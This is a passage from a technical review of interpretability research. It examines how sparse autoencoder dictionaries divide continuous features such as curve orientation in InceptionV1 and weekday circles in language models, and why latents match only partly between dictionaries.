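A real dictionary has to spread a limited number of latents over many features. To model this, Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent responds to only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces are perpendicular to one another. The loss then splits into one term per feature, and training amounts to choosing the numbers $n_i$ that minimise

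$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs that contain feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to that feature, $L_i$ is the lowest loss possible with $n_i$ latents, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary.

A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent and gains nothing from another. If all features were like this, the best dictionary would give one latent to each of the $N$ most common. A manifold can go on using more. In the model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on every manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, which means that $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for all of them. Hence

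$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges, so the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the most common manifold has about a third of all latents in a large dictionary, and doubling the dictionary raises the number of features with at least one latent by only 62%.

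The number of latents on a manifold therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and on how common the feature is. When $\beta < \alpha$, doubling the dictionary size doubles the number of latents on each manifold. When $\alpha < \beta$, the number grows more slowly, as $N^{\gamma}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a feature that occurs twice as often has about 1.9 times as many latents.

Regardless of the random seed, latents can match only partly because two dictionaries place different numbers of them on the same circle. If one dictionary has eight latents on a circle and a larger one has 12, the 12 arcs cannot all nest inside the eight. Two language models might represent the weekdays on the same circle, but if one is trained on more text about dates, its dictionary may divide the circle more finely. For two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same network and data, the model predicts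 equal numbers of latents on the circle, so any difference in number would have to come from training that stops short of the optimum.

Michaud and colleagues also simulated an extreme case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and all the others are either present or absent. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ far below it. A dictionary with 100 million latents then finds only 3 million features and uses the other 97 million latents on the manifold. Setting $\beta = 0.05$ and balancing the marginal gains gives a similar figure of about 2.9 million features. This allocation is strange, but it minimises the loss because the 97 million missing features are so rare. Giving each of them a latent would lower the loss by only about 0.001 in total, on a scale where the manifold has a loss of 1 when it has a single latent.

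Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow hyperspheres of six to eight dimensions. They measured it between 100 and 10,000 latents, a hundredfold increase that reduced the loss by about a fifth. But the lower limit of 0.0975 applies to these spheres too, so the curve must eventually flatten, and the model's conclusions for unlimited $N$ don't apply to them.

### When the feature also varies in strength

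In the same study, the SAEs stopped tiling when the points could lie at any distance between 0.5 and 2 from the origin. With both ReLU and JumpReLU, the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents for a feature in $d$ dimensions. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes with two latents each, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. Michaud and colleagues consider this setting more realistic because real features vary in intensity, and they call the result probably the strongest argument against the runaway tiling in their simulation.

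A plateau at $2d$ would give two dictionaries the same number of latents, but their axes would still be arbitrary if the data had no preferred direction. On a plane, the latents would still match at a cosine threshold of 0.7, but in $d$ dimensions a latent's best partner is only guaranteed a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt{d}$. In eight dimensions this minimum is 0.35, and some rotations between the dictionaries put all 16 latents at it. Two dictionaries could then capture exactly the same subspace and have no matches at a threshold of 0.7.

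Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in, since neither exponent is known. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they are active. On a logarithmic plot the frequencies fall with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. The evidence is weak in either case, because tiling distorts the frequencies by turning one common feature into several rarer latents. They also make a second estimate, which they call highly speculative, using exponents from the scaling laws of language models. It puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34, above the $\beta$ of the hollow spheres.

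They also looked directly for heavy tiling, in which thousands of latents cover one low-dimensional manifold. Many of those latents should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries do, and when one latent in such a pair is dead, the other often responds to single digits or letters. They wonder whether these latents began to tile a manifold during training before one of each pair died. In a dictionary of 7,680 latents for InceptionV1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction had very close neighbours, but these could be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

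### Forty-eight manifolds at once

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark that combines 48 manifolds in one 128-dimensional space. The manifolds are of eight types, with six variants each: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (a sheet rolled into a spiral), helices, flat discs and line segments. Each manifold lies in its own randomly oriented subspace. An activation vector is the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise.

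They centred every manifold and rescaled it so that large shapes would not dominate the loss. This makes the benchmark less varied than it looks. The six circles differ from one another only in size, as do the spheres, the discs and the segments, so after rescaling, half of the 48 manifolds are copies of four shapes.

Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these vectors, using nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25. To test for capture, they measured how well a few latents could reconstruct one manifold by themselves. They took all the inputs that contain the manifold and picked $n$ latents one after another, each time choosing the decoder direction that explained the most remaining variance. They then set every other latent to zero, decoded, and compared the result $\hat m^{(n)}$ with the manifold's true contribution $m$:

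$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat m^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar m\|^2},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average contribution. This is the restricted $R^2$. A value near 1, with $n$ equal to the manifold's ambient dimension, indicates that a small fixed group captures the manifold.

This standard is impossible to meet for some shapes. For example, two latents with non-negative activations cannot cover a centred circle. Their restricted $R^2$ is always below 0.75, and at most 0.5 if their directions are at right angles, whereas three latents could reach 1. Bhalla and colleagues also report scores for up to two latents more than the ambient dimension.

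Averaged over the manifolds, the restricted $R^2$ was highest near $k = 4$ and fell on both sides, although $k = 3$ was the only lower value tested. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes. At low $k$, several manifolds share latents, and each manifold is shattered across unrelated groups. At intermediate $k$, a compact group of latents spans each manifold's subspace. Dilution occurs at high $k$, where many redundant latents are active at every point and no longer specialise.

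The values of $k$ at which capture begins and ends are less clear. Each input contains four manifolds, so $k = 4$ allows only one active latent per manifold on average, but a group of axes needs several active together. The average ambient dimension in the benchmark is 2.6, so representing four manifolds by their axes takes about 10 or 11 active latents. In the same study, the couplings between latents, estimated from patterns of joint activity, separated most cleanly into one block per manifold at $k$ of about 8 to 16, which agrees better with this estimate than the peak at $k = 4$ does. That peak may mean only that a few latents represent most of each manifold at $k = 4$, before larger budgets spread the representation over more of them.

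The regimes also depend on two measures of how latents cover a manifold. Receptive-field spread compares the typical distance between points where a latent is active with the typical distance between points on the whole manifold. It runs from 0 for a very local latent to 1 for one that is active everywhere. Support size counts the latents that are active on at least 10% of a manifold's points. This cut-off misses fine tiling, because a circle divided evenly among 12 latents, with only one active at a time, would have a support size of zero. Such a tiling is quite possible with 512 latents for 48 manifolds, or about 11 each.

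The sparsity budget can therefore change what a latent represents, even when the data and the number of latents stay the same. A latent that covers one arc of a circle at one value of $k$ may correspond to several broad, overlapping latents at another. At low $k$, a latent that is used for both a circle and a helix could also match two unrelated latents in another dictionary. The allocation model leaves this case out by assuming that each latent belongs to one feature.

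The benchmark is also simpler than a real network in ways that affect matching. All 48 manifolds are equally common, so it cannot test whether common features receive more latents. It samples positions on each manifold uniformly, which builds in much of the symmetry that lets tilings rotate. The manifolds' ambient dimensions add up to 126, so they could all fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping, but their random placement makes them overlap somewhat. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) criticise common synthetic tests as too small, unstandardised and unrealistic. Their own benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, includes correlated and hierarchical features, but its 16,384 features are single directions, so it has no curved shapes to divide.

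### Training repeatedly on the same shape

Testing directly whether learned directions are free to rotate requires many training runs on one shape. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, did this with small ReLU autoencoders. They first used data from a round Gaussian cloud, where every angle is equally likely and the radius varies. Networks with four hidden units learned four evenly spaced directions. The orientation of the whole set differed between runs and kept drifting as training continued.

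When the network had 15 units and an L1 penalty, only four units stayed active. For a two-dimensional feature, four is $2d$, which is also where the loss levelled off in the experiments of Michaud and colleagues. The penalty reduced the number of active units but did not fix their angle, and they ended in different positions in the three runs shown. There is more freedom in higher dimensions, since a rotation has one angle in the plane and 45 in ten dimensions.

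They then trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of a single handwritten Japanese character. Only the angle varied, and the hidden units roughly tiled it. The main comparison used the runs that ended with 15 active units, which suggests that the number of tiles also varied between runs. The offset of the tiling had almost no correlation with the reconstruction loss (0.03), but it did affect how similar two networks appeared. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two codes by measuring whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both, fell steeply as the difference in offset grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Rotating a pixel image is only approximately a symmetry, so the offset can evidently remain free without a perfect circle.

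CKA compares whole codes, so this experiment doesn't give a matching score for individual latents. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the effect of the offset depends on how much the units overlap. If each unit is active on half the circle, an offset can change the similarity by at most 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.01 with 24. If the units become narrower as their number grows, the effect need not disappear. Overlap also matters for individual latents. With 24 latents that each cover half the circle, the worst possible offset still leaves an activation similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.50 for 24 latents that never overlap. Heavy overlap, which is typical of dilution, could therefore make two dictionaries match better than a clean tiling would.

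Neither Michaud and colleagues nor Bhalla and colleagues report matching latents between two runs on their synthetic data. Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents between runs, but their features were fixed directions instead of continuous shapes. Directions crowded into a shared plane did not reappear reliably, while the others almost always did. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, used curved features but compared blocks of three directions. These blocks matched almost one to one between two seeds, except where a feature tended to split across blocks.

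## Curve orientation in vision networks

Curve orientation is the best-documented case of a continuous feature that different methods divide differently. Researchers have described it in a single network, InceptionV1, in terms of individual neurons, the latents of sparse autoencoders, and one large block of directions. InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014, trained on ImageNet photographs. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same computation at every position in the image and produces one activation vector per position.

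A curve here means a short arc with an inside and an outside. Turning an arch by 180 degrees makes it a bowl, so a curve's orientation repeats only after 360 degrees, while a straight line looks the same after 180.

### Neurons that divide the circle

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a family of neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron is most active at a particular orientation. When the researchers adjusted an image to make one of these neurons as active as possible, the result was a curve, and the photographs that activated it most strongly also contained curves at the expected orientation. When they rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also traced the weights into and out of these neurons, and found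 that weights set by hand could reproduce much of the neurons' behaviour.

The most useful evidence about tiling comes from artificial drawings of curves. A researcher can choose the angle of a drawn curve and record each neuron's activation as the angle changes, whereas a photograph has no label for the orientation of its curves. A radial tuning curve plots these activations around a circle, with the drawing's angle as the direction and the activation as the distance from the centre, so each neuron appears as a petal.

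Mixed3b has ten curve-detecting neurons, and each stops responding about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. Their preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and a few smaller ones, so together the neurons cover the full circle only roughly. With even spacing, two or three neurons would respond to every curve. The cutoff also varies with curvature, because a tightly bent arc contains more orientations than a gentle one and so activates a neuron over a wider range of angles.

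This tiling arose as the network learned to classify photographs, not from a sparse dictionary. The loss rewarded correct labels rather than sparse reconstruction. As early as 2020, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* also gave a continuous description, listing curve orientation among the "tuning dimensions" of InceptionV1, paths through activation space that correspond to a gradual change in the image.

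### The same family in other networks

Olah and colleagues used curve detectors as a leading example for their claim that analogous features form across models and tasks. They reported curve neurons in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and showed examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. They called this evidence anecdotal, and added that a correlation between neurons in two networks would not prove that the neurons detect the same feature, since a fur detector could also be highly correlated with a detector for dogs' bodies.

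Their claim is about the family of curve detectors, not individual detectors. They did not compare preferred orientations between networks, so AlexNet's neurons could prefer orientations exactly in the gaps between those that InceptionV1's neurons prefer.

Because every network can receive the same drawn curves, preferred orientations can be compared in degrees, without aligning the activation spaces. If two networks each have ten evenly spaced curve neurons, every neuron has a partner in the other network within 18 degrees, whatever the offset between the two sets. For a random offset, the average distance is 9 degrees, so only distances well below this would suggest that the networks tend to learn the same orientations. They might, because horizons and walls make some orientations more common than others in photographs.

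### Latents that fill the gaps

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on five early layers. InceptionV1 splits some layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. For mixed3b, Gorton trained the SAE only on the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found the curve neurons concentrated. This SAE had eight latents per neuron in that branch.

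Some latents responded to drawn curves much as the known neurons did, while others preferred orientations in the gaps. Gorton judged the resemblance from the tuning plots, not from a matching score, and gave no count of the new latents. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic survey. The examples show that latents exist in several of the gaps, but not how evenly the whole set covers the circle.

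Even so, the encoder computes every latent from the neurons' activations, so a latent cannot respond to an orientation that does not affect them. The network therefore represented the orientations missing among the neurons that researchers had labelled as curve detectors, using other neurons or combinations of neurons.

Some of these other neurons are "double curve" detectors, which respond to two very different orientations. Gorton found that one of them, neuron 359 in mixed3b, corresponded mainly to three latents, one for each curve and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and those of the single-curve latents grew.

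This result supports Gorton's suspicion. Suppose the two curves have perpendicular directions of length one. When both are present at full strength, representing them with two single-curve latents gives an L1 norm of 2, while using one latent that points midway between them gives 1.41. If the curves often occurred together, a higher L1 penalty should therefore have strengthened the double-curve latent, but the opposite happened. The neuron's partial match also depends on this training setting. It has three counterparts in the dictionary, and their relative strengths change with the penalty even though the network stays the same.

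In a later experiment on all branches of mixed3b together, the curve latents were among those most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weights there. A dictionary for the 5×5 branch alone therefore captures most of the network's representation of curves, but its decoder directions omit the part in the other branches.

### One dictionary for all rotations

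*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) builds rotation into the dictionary. A crosscoder is an SAE variant in which one set of latents reconstructs several related activation vectors at once, such as those from different layers. A group crosscoder reconstructs the activations from transformed copies of the same image. Gorton used 16 rotations, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, and a mirror image of each, for a total of 32 copies.

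For every copy, the method takes the activation vector in mixed3b at the place that corresponds to the same point of the original image. The encoder receives only the vector $x_0$ from the unchanged image, but the decoder has to predict all 32 vectors, joined end to end as $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

The loss is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, in which each activation counts in proportion to the length of its decoder vector.

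Each decoder vector has 32 segments, one for each copy of the image. For a latent that responds to an arch, the segment for the unchanged image points in the direction for an arch, the segment for a quarter turn points in the direction for an arch lying on its side, and so on for the other rotations. A latent that responds to the sideways arch should have the same segments in a different order, and moving them round by four places aligns the two latents.

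To find such pairs, Gorton tried every transformation and kept the highest cosine,

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\,\cos\big(d_i,\; g(d_j)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, and $g$ reorders the segments without changing their contents. Two latents for different orientations can have a low cosine in their original order and still have an $S_{ij}$ close to 1. When Gorton used this measure to draw a map of the latents, they fell into clusters that largely corresponded to the families researchers had earlier proposed by hand. A map of ordinary SAE latents for the same layer also showed structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

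Comparing the segments of a single latent shows its symmetry. The segments of the curve latents matched only after a 360-degree turn, while those of a line latent also matched after 180 degrees.

A tiling of a symmetric circle can start at any angle, and the measure $S_{ij}$ ignores this starting angle. With rotations every 22.5 degrees, any two orientations can be brought within 11.25 degrees of each other, so curve latents from two differently placed tilings could still count as members of one family. Gorton used the measure only within one dictionary. It also requires the researcher to choose in advance an input transformation known to move latents along the manifold, such as image rotation for curves.

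A group crosscoder groups the curve latents, but each latent still covers its own range of orientations. Gorton mentioned evidence that these latents form a manifold, but cited a social media post for it.

### One block for the whole circle

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a block-sparse featurizer, a dictionary that switches its directions on and off in groups, and found one block of 16 directions that was active for curves of every orientation. Their radial tuning plots compare this block with individual neurons and SAE latents, each of which responds only to a narrow range of orientations. The caption describes the latents as coming from a TopK SAE but credits Gorton, whose SAEs used an L1 penalty, so it is unclear which dictionary the plot shows.

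To study the shape inside the block, Fel and colleagues presented drawn curves at 1,800 orientations and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ to the reconstruction. Since $\theta$ is periodic, the contribution traces a closed loop, which they split into Fourier harmonics:

$$m(\theta) = \bar m + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(a_\omega \cos\omega\theta + b_\omega \sin\omega\theta\big).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average contribution, and $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors. Harmonic $\omega$ goes around its own plane $\omega$ times while the curve turns once. The first harmonic alone distinguishes all orientations, the second has the same value for an arch and a bowl, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. Harmonic $\omega$'s share of the variance is $\|a_\omega\|^2 + \|b_\omega\|^2$ divided by the sum of this quantity over all harmonics.

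| Share of variance in harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Contribution of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus noise, passed through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Idealised ring of neurons (calculated below) | 45.2% | 31.4% | 16.3% | 5.6% |

The first three rows come from Fel and colleagues. A plain circle would have only the first harmonic, but in the block the first three together account for 89% of the variance. Any periodic response can be written as a sum of harmonics, so they tested whether the higher ones were an artefact. They kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics almost disappeared. The block cannot have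 created them by switching on and off, because it was active at every orientation and so acted as a linear map.

The test rules out noise, but the higher harmonics have a simpler possible explanation than a special Fourier code. Suppose each curve neuron's activation is $\cos 2t$ when the curve is at an angle $t$ from the neuron's preferred orientation, up to 45 degrees on either side, and zero beyond that. This is a plain bump about as wide as the real petals. A ring of such neurons gives the shares in the last row of the table, which are close to those of the network's raw response. The higher harmonics may therefore arise only because each neuron responds to a limited range of orientations.

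In the block, the second and third harmonics have only about half as much variance, relative to the first, as they do in the network's raw response. The block recovers the loop as one connected shape but smooths it.

Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain why the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. Neurons in the layers before mixed3b often show a weaker version of this, with a small additional response to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. Combining harmonics can produce the same pattern. For example, $\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta$ has a peak of 3 at the preferred orientation and a smaller peak of 1 at 180 degrees from it.

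### Two partial views of one shape

The calculation for the ring of neurons also shows why very different tilings can correspond to loops of the same shape. Changing a neuron's preferred orientation shifts the phases of its harmonics but doesn't change their sizes, so the shares in the table depend on the form of the bumps, not their positions. Two rings of evenly spaced neurons with the same tuning therefore have loops of the same shape, even if they have no preferred orientations in common, provided each ring has enough neurons to represent every harmonic that matters.

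Some SAE latents respond to parts of the loop that no single labelled neuron covered. The block contains both these parts and the parts that the neurons covered, which supports the reading that neurons and latents are partial views of one representation. If so, a latent without a matching neuron is not evidence of a separate feature.

The harmonics also lower the decoder similarity between two offset tilings, as they did on the loop with four equal harmonics. When the first four harmonics have the same shares as in the raw response, two eight-latent dictionaries offset by half a tile have a decoder similarity of about 0.69. With 16 latents in each dictionary, still offset by half a tile, the similarity rises to 0.92. At a threshold of 0.7, the eight-latent dictionaries would narrowly fail to match and the 16-latent ones would match easily, although all of them divide the same loop.

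Fel and colleagues go further and call the division into many latents an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. They argue that an ordinary sparsity constraint favours using few active directions, so the SAE approximates a point on the manifold with one nearby latent instead of representing it with a full set of axes. This explains the latents but not why the neurons also tile the circle, since no such constraint applied to them.

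They also describe the curve neurons as reading from the manifold, which is backwards within a single layer. The neurons' activations are the coordinates of the activation vector, so the manifold consists of their joint activity, and only later layers can read from it. How those layers use it is still an open question. Olah and colleagues found that curve neurons in mixed3b receive positive weights from earlier curve neurons of similar orientation and negative weights from those of opposing orientation, in a pattern that rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation. This looks like communication between tiles. But if the weight between two neurons depends only on the difference between their orientations, an evenly spaced ring of neurons passes on each harmonic separately, multiplied by its own constant, so the weights can be described equally well in terms of the whole loop.

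A researcher could get stronger evidence by moving an activation along the loop without changing the image and checking whether later layers respond as if the curve had turned. Fel and colleagues steered an image generator in a similar way for other concepts, such as pretzels, but reported no such experiment on curves in InceptionV1.

Capturing the manifold in a single block also depends on the block size, which is chosen before training. The block has 16 directions, more than the ten curve neurons in mixed3b, so its advantage is that it treats the manifold as one unit. The first four harmonics already take up eight dimensions, so a featurizer with blocks of three directions would have to spread them over several blocks. Two training runs might then divide the loop differently again. Fel and colleagues report one curve block and no repeated runs.

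All three descriptions come from InceptionV1, so they cannot show that AlexNet or VGG19 has the same loop. Similar harmonic shares in another network would be weak evidence, since any ring of neurons with tuning curves about 90 degrees wide has roughly these shares. Even a perfect alignment might mean little, because two perfectly even loops with the same shares can always be rotated onto each other. Comparing where the loops are uneven would be more informative, because it would test whether both networks separate the same orientations more finely.

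## Weekdays, years and colours in language models

Arbitrary division can explain mismatched latents in language models only where activations fill the shape being divided. InceptionV1 has a continuum to represent because a curve can have any orientation, but there are only seven days of the week. If a language model's activations occupy seven separate points on the weekday circle, with none in between, a dictionary has little freedom in where to divide the circle. Partial matches between weekday latents would then need another explanation.

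### How clustering revealed the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekday circle by a general search. They grouped latents in SAE dictionaries for the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For each group, they set all other latents to zero and decoded, which left only the part of each activation that the group represents. They plotted the result with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. In GPT-2, one group gave a circle of weekdays, another a circle of months and a third a circle of the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. Mistral had circles for days and months.

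The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured overall intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a flat circle.

The search relies on tiling, where a dictionary represents a circle with many latents that have similar directions. Engels and colleagues expected a sparsity penalty to favour this over representing the circle with two latents that are active together. Grouping by cosine similarity collects latents with similar directions, but it would miss a circle represented by two perpendicular latents, because their cosine similarity is zero.

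To tell real multi-dimensional features from accidental ones, Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into simpler parts. A feature splits into parts $a$ and $b$ if they are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be. It also splits if it is a mixture, in which $b$ is zero on some fraction of the inputs and those inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds with one direction each are a mixture. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates are not independent, since one narrows the other down to two values, and it is not a mixture, since a straight line meets it in at most two points.

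Real data never satisfy these conditions exactly, so they use two indices. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line,

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big),$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two.

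Taken literally, the definition excludes seven isolated points. A line through any two days contains two sevenths of the data and misses the other five days, which makes the feature a mixture. A continuous circle passes the test because a line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability. The softened index differs little between the two cases, at 0.29 for seven equally frequent points on a regular heptagon and 0.22 for a uniform circle. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a circle is continuous.

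### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the models use the circles. They asked each model questions such as which day is two days after Monday, with 49 questions for weekdays and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions, and Mistral solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it has both circles.

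For the intervention, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle. They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position and replaced everything outside this plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The plane from the SAE group worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's output score exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.58 with the fitted map and 2.01 with the SAE plane. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still gave an advantage of 2.32, while the fitted map had almost no effect. Several layers evidently share the plane identified from the group of latents, whatever the positions of the individual latents.

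They also placed the activation at points all over the disc and found that the day with the highest score depended mainly on the angle. The answer is always one of seven days, so a map of the results necessarily divides the disc into regions and cannot show whether the network treats the angle as continuous.

When Engels and colleagues plotted the SAE reconstructions, the days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, which suggested seven separate points rather than a continuous circle. To test this, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations in layer 30. The early versions lay slightly towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next, which they took as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

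### How latents cover the shapes in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues examined a wider range of concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used sentence templates that varied one quantity, such as a temperature, a person's age, a year or the hexadecimal code of a colour. In PCA plots, temperatures and ages formed lines, weekdays a circle and years a helix. Colours formed a bowl-like surface. Hue varied around the bowl, and lightness varied along a further dimension.

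They trained five SAE designs on 500 million tokens: the standard L1 design, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token, and Matryoshka trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents.

Bhalla and colleagues measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each manifold, as in their synthetic benchmark. The variance explained, averaged over manifolds and dictionary designs, rose with the number of latents and levelled off only when that number was well above the manifolds' ambient dimensions. Requiring activations to be non-negative accounts for little of this excess, since non-negative combinations of $k+1$ well-placed directions can reach every point in $k$ dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries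 dilute the manifolds over many partly redundant latents. The average could hide large differences between manifolds, such as a line of temperatures and a circle of days.

In plots of each dictionary's ten strongest latents for years, each latent's activation varied smoothly and covered a restricted set of years, though not always one continuous stretch. In most designs, some latents responded to the last digit of the year, activating once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. This resembles a grid of decades and final digits more than a row of separate intervals. The 199 years in the test span about 20 decades, so 20 decade latents and 10 digit latents could identify every year.

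The way people write numbers fixes the boundaries of such a division. If each latent covered a ten-year stretch, the stretches could begin in any year, but a latent for the last digit has only ten natural versions. Most designs learned last-digit latents, which suggests that decimal notation makes some latents reproducible even on a long, finely divided manifold.

For the weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the space of the first three principal components, ran each through the SAE and coloured it by its most active latent. Latents were selective for individual days, but the shapes of their regions depended on the SAE's design. TopK dictionaries tended to divide the space by angle, and L1 dictionaries by flat boundaries. The sampled points are artificial, so a difference in how dictionaries divide the space between Monday and Tuesday affects their latents' activations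 on real text only if real activations occur there.

They also moved activations from one day's average to the next, and the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. This shows that the network can process intermediate points, but not that it ever produces them.

### Seven spokes instead of a ring

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the arcs between the days mean anything. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the activations for each day over many sentences and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

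They first moved the weekday token's activation around this curve in equal steps at layer 2 and recorded the effects at layer 28 and on the output. The response barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. When they moved the activation at layer 28 instead, the output changed much more smoothly. They attribute the difference to the layers in between, which can amplify or suppress differences in position, whereas a change near the end of the model passes almost directly into the output scores. A smooth response to steering at a late layer is therefore poor evidence that a representation is continuous.

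They also measured sensitivity, meaning how strongly a very small change in layer 2 affects the later layer. Overall sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the network was between days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
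| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large only along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it is weak even there. The day names' scores contribute to the pattern, but removing them left seven smaller peaks. Gupta and colleagues also note that no one has established whether low sensitivity reliably marks the places where activations normally occur. The second half of their study matters more for dictionaries, because an SAE's loss depends on where the activations lie, not on what later layers do with them.

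#### Looking for activations between the days

Time of day is the most obvious candidate explanation for the arcs. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days. As Engels and colleagues had found, early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

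They then used prompts that ended just before a clock time, such as a sentence about when a train leaves on Wednesday. If the ring represented continuous time, moving the day halfway to its neighbour should shift the predicted time by about 12 hours, but the shift was less than 0.02 hours. Llama does represent the time of day, but on a separate axis that runs from early to late. A change of the same size along that axis, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other.

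The arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences in which a flight usually leaves on one day and sometimes on another, and varied the balance in five steps. As the balance became more even, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. When they analysed the days separately, most activations lay near one of the two spokes. The result is clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, whose arcs matter most for tiling, the spokes are too close together to separate the clusters cleanly.

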